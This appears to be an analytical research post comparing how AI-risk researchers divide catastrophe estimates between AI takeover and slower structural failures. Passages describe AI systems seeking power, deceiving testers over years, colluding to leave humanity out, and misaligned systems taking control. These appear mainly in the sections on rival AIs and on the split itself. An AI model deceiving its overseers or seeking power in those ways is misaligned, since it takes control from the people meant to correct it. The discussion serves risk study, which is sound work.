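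The categories are this unstable because many of these catastrophes need two things to go wrong. Shah remarked, and Critch accepted, that the Production Web is plausible only if coordination and intent alignment both fail. If so, either perfect alignment or perfect coordination would remove all of the risk. Each failure is in that sense responsible for 100% of it, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the risk into shares that add up to 100%, such as counting only the first failure or only the last.

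One commenter made a more substantive argument, that Christiano's scenario of AI pursuing easily measured goals becomes a lasting catastrophe only if the systems also seek power. Otherwise people could repair them, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation algorithm that originally maximised clicks. If that is right, the scenario belongs with takeover, and war is the only named scenario in the 2020 survey that could still count as structural. That would roughly halve the structural share, which is 31% when war and measurable goals are counted together. The objection also applies to Critch's process unless competition can stop people from repairing a system that doesn't resist them.

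The structural share also varies because people treat unassigned probability differently. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo recommends stating separately the probability that a claim is true, the probability that it is false and the probability left over for flaws in one's model. He says that people, himself included, often add the leftover probability to "false" if they think the other side has the burden of proof. Someone who treats takeover as the established danger and structural failure as the claim that needs proving could reduce the structural share this way without noticing. Ngo considers adding the leftover to "false" unprincipled, and he avoids it in his reply to Christiano by stating the 33% separately.

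### Extinction by 2050, or a ruined future within ten years

Critch counted only futures in which everyone is dead, while Christiano counted every irreversible failure. Christiano's estimates can be partly converted to Critch's measure because he gives separate figures for the deaths of most humans, 11% in a takeover and 9% otherwise. Counting only these deaths gives a total of 20%, and the share outside takeover falls from 52% to 45%. This leaves out the 15 points for dystopia, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, which include the slow failures closest to what Critch and Kulveit worry about.

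Counting only extinction could change the share again. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Greenblatt expects about half of living people to die if AI takes over, but gives only a 25% chance that a takeover leads to literal extinction within 300 years. Applying that 25% to Christiano's 22% for takeover gives 5.5 points of extinction by takeover. If Christiano's other 9 points were all extinctions, as he loosely assumed, the share outside takeover would be 62%. The three definitions of the outcome therefore give shares of 45%, 52% and 62% for the same scenarios.

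Including non-lethal disasters would change Critch's 2024 share much less, because his total is already 85%. Even if the remaining 15% of futures were also ruined, the total would be 100% and the structural share would be between 50% and 65%.

The deadline matters more for Critch. By his dates, loss of control accounts for at least 28 percentage points of extinction completed by 2040 and industrial dehumanization for at most 10, so the structural share of extinctions completed by then is at most 26%, and probably much lower. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% in the comments on the 2026 survey, and said takeover was the main reason he expected massive loss of life in the next decade. Critch could agree with this, since it covers only one decade.

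People also differ widely in how much of their "doom" estimate consists of extinction. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction by that date makes up at least three quarters of his doom estimate. The commenter's own figures were 60% and 10%, which makes the share only a sixth. *Varieties of Doom* reports that its author used to give 12% for doom in private conversations, with the warning that the word seemed to combine several different things.

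The term "permanent disempowerment" is hardly clearer. One respondent to the 2026 survey didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if present-day humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have even now over how they spend their time.

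It is also unclear whether a dictatorship that eventually ends should count as a catastrophe. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* imagined an immortal tyrant who rules for a thousand years and then loses power or has a change of heart. Such a future would be terrible for everyone living in it, but humanity's long-run prospects might survive, so it is neither good nor irreversibly ruined. A person who doesn't count it as a catastrophe gets a lower figure for misuse and a higher structural share.

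Most of this variation arises because researchers estimate different outcomes by different dates, and a survey could remove it by specifying one outcome and one year. But a shared definition would not settle the moral disagreement over whether it is a catastrophe for people to be comfortable but powerless. This disagreement affects the slow scenarios more than the violent ones because people are much more likely to end up alive and comfortable in the slow ones.

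### Easier alignment does not always raise the share

Researchers' views on how hard it is to align AI affect their estimates of takeover risk. These views can also affect their estimates of what happens if takeover is avoided, because aligned systems might help people make and keep agreements.

A researcher who sees a 40% chance of takeover, and a 50% chance of structural failure if there is no takeover, has a total risk of 70% and a structural share of 43%. If alignment turns out to be easy, and takeover falls to 10% while nothing else changes, the share rises to 82%. But if the aligned systems are also good negotiators, and the conditional chance of structural failure falls to 10%, the total is only 19% and the structural share is 47%, close to the original. Two people can therefore report similar shares even though one is far more optimistic about both risks.

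Someone who expects alignment to be easy but expects little help with coordination will report a large structural share. One commenter on Critch's post saw no strong reason to think near-term loss of control was the larger danger, partly because overseeing near-term AI might be technically easy. Critch makes a similar distinction in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He is glad people are working on obedience but thinks obedience does nothing about users who don't mind if humanity dies out.

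Kosoy, Shulman and Greenblatt argue that aligned AI would solve coordination, which implies a low s. If Critch accepted their arguments enough to cut his s from 77% to 10%, and kept his 35% for loss of control, his structural share would fall from 59% to 16%. He and they disagree about how governments, companies and shareholders would behave after receiving good advice, not about definitions.

### Would rival AI systems protect people?

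Critch sees the largest risk in competition among many AI systems, but that competition might also keep any one of them from doing much harm. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review his report on power-seeking AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) replied in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, giving his views as of about July that year. He thought a dangerous system would be much easier to correct than Carlsmith supposed, because it would appear in a world already full of other advanced AI.

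Aschenbrenner saw human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. In his example, China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and probably seeks power, but it has not taken over the world. Amazon's goals differ from humanity's, but the rest of society still more or less steers it towards useful ends.

He expected AI to be similar. Specialised defensive systems would resist hacking, and American and Chinese military AI would have strong reasons to fight each other rather than combine against humans. If a rogue system needed more computing power, governments could stop shipments of chips or bomb its data centres. He also thought societies were too cautious about new technology, citing governments that suspended a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

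Aschenbrenner allowed two main exceptions. Many systems might fail in the same way and deceive people, or one system might improve so suddenly that nothing else could match it. He thought the first was implausible because every system would have to keep up the deception through testing and years of use, and any one of them could expose the others.

Aschenbrenner estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Only part of that tenfold gap comes directly from his argument about rivals. He also lowered the chance that people could build the relevant systems from 65% to 25%. With Carlsmith's 65%, his estimate was about 1.3%. He halved the chance that harmful power-seeking would grow until humanity was disempowered, from 40% to 20%. He cut the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe from 95% to 50%, partly because he thought people would tolerate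 a takeover only by AI that was no more than slightly misaligned, and partly because AI might have better values than humans do.

Carlsmith answered in the same document by separating the claim that one AI system will take over from the claim that misaligned systems as a group will become much more capable than humans and the tools humans control. His report depends only on the second claim. Humans compete fiercely with one another, but that hasn't given chimpanzees any power. Carlsmith also imagined several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched and hold one another in check, but the world still ends up devoted to generating clicks because no human institution can compete with any of them.

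Carlsmith thought Aschenbrenner needed to show that humans would stay competitive, not just that AI systems would have rivals. Humans could stay competitive by building aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. They might also rely on existing armies or control of computing power, but Carlsmith regarded these as temporary fixes at best. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so a rogue system might need only a small fraction of the world's supply to be dangerous. Using one misaligned system to fight another is also a problem, because people who want their system to win have a reason to give it more resources and independence.

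Carlsmith also thought misalignment would probably be correlated across AI systems. If nobody has worked out how to align advanced AI, every developer's systems will have the same defect, and humans could lose even if the systems don't conspire. But he accepted that a slower, multipolar transition would probably involve complicated bargaining between humans and AI systems that were not yet overwhelmingly powerful, which he found somewhat reassuring.

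Carlsmith's argument is stronger than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner's precedents come from a world in which every powerful organisation depends on people. Amazon needs customers and staff, and China's army needs soldiers, so competition between such organisations gives ordinary people some influence. Kulveit and Duvenaud mainly argue that AI removes this dependence. Competition between organisations that no longer need people could continue indefinitely without protecting anyone. Aschenbrenner's point is more convincing for the first few years, when humans still own the factories and weapons, and it gives a good reason to doubt that a single early system could take over.

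Aschenbrenner and Critch both expect developers to solve the basic problem of getting AI to do roughly what its users want, because a product that doesn't is useless. Aschenbrenner concludes that the danger is around half a per cent. Critch thinks the most likely form of extinction begins with this success, because companies will trust obedient systems with everything. They disagree about whether competition among useful machines keeps the machines in check for humans' benefit or puts pressure on humans to step aside.

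Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out, which suggests that rivalry between AIs would not protect people because it would end. One objection is that AIs would find it hard to unite secretly, because companies will have every reason to inspect their own systems closely, while the systems of different companies remain opaque to one another. The person who raised this objection did not think it made the world safe. Even if AIs don't conspire, there is still an economy of companies, states and AI systems that nobody knows how to keep aligned with humanity.

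These views have opposite effects on the split. Successful checks would lower the estimates for both takeover and structural failure. Cooperation among AIs would raise the takeover estimate, while competition that pushes humans aside would raise the structural estimate if the AIs mostly obeyed their users. Carlsmith's world of click-maximisers counts as takeover because the systems are misaligned and end up in control, even though it resembles Critch's scenario in almost every other way. Part of this dispute is therefore again about categories, but whether humans can remain competitive is a factual question, and the answer affects the total risk estimate as well as the structural share.

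### Do researchers favour the risks they study?

Critch and Kulveit both work on interactions among many AI systems and assign those interactions the largest share of their total risk estimates, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have spent their careers on controlling superintelligence and expect a takeover. People may naturally overestimate the danger they know best, because they can picture it in more detail, have heard more of the arguments for it, and may have reasons to want it to matter.

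This is only a hypothesis, and some evidence counts against it. Christiano specialises in takeover but put slightly more than half of his total on other dangers, which he said he had thought about only in passing. Critch worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, in 2015 and 2016, but moved from its subject to a different one.

Critch's reasons for that move also show why any bias would be hard to measure. He chose multipolar risk because he thought others would neglect it, and he is still drawn to slower dangers partly because he believes he has been good at anticipating technology about five years ahead. A person might choose a field because they already think its risk is large, or because few others work on it, and could then report a large share even if working in the field hadn't changed their mind. In the 2020 survey, policy specialists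 worried only slightly more than technical researchers about war and misuse, so a person's broad profession probably has little effect, though a narrower research community could have more.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to learn them. The study measured concern about AI rather than how people divide their estimates between kinds of catastrophe, but any link between a researcher's field and that division would leave the same uncertainty about which caused which.

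Social influence could matter too. The critic of the February 2026 survey guessed that the people at the meeting represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied, about the recommended essays on coups, that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed several communities with different outlooks, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle, academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause, and people working on multi-agent and political risks. A survey that recruited mainly from one of these could produce a structural share typical of that community.

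Better evidence would come from asking researchers to divide the risk when they enter a field and again some years later, and asking the same of people who considered that field but chose another. The closest evidence so far is from the 2020 survey, in which 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for a sudden takeover by one superintelligence since their first year in the field. They were recalling their earlier views, and the survey had no comparison group, but one would not expect this result if working on AI risk simply made people more attached to its best-known scenario.
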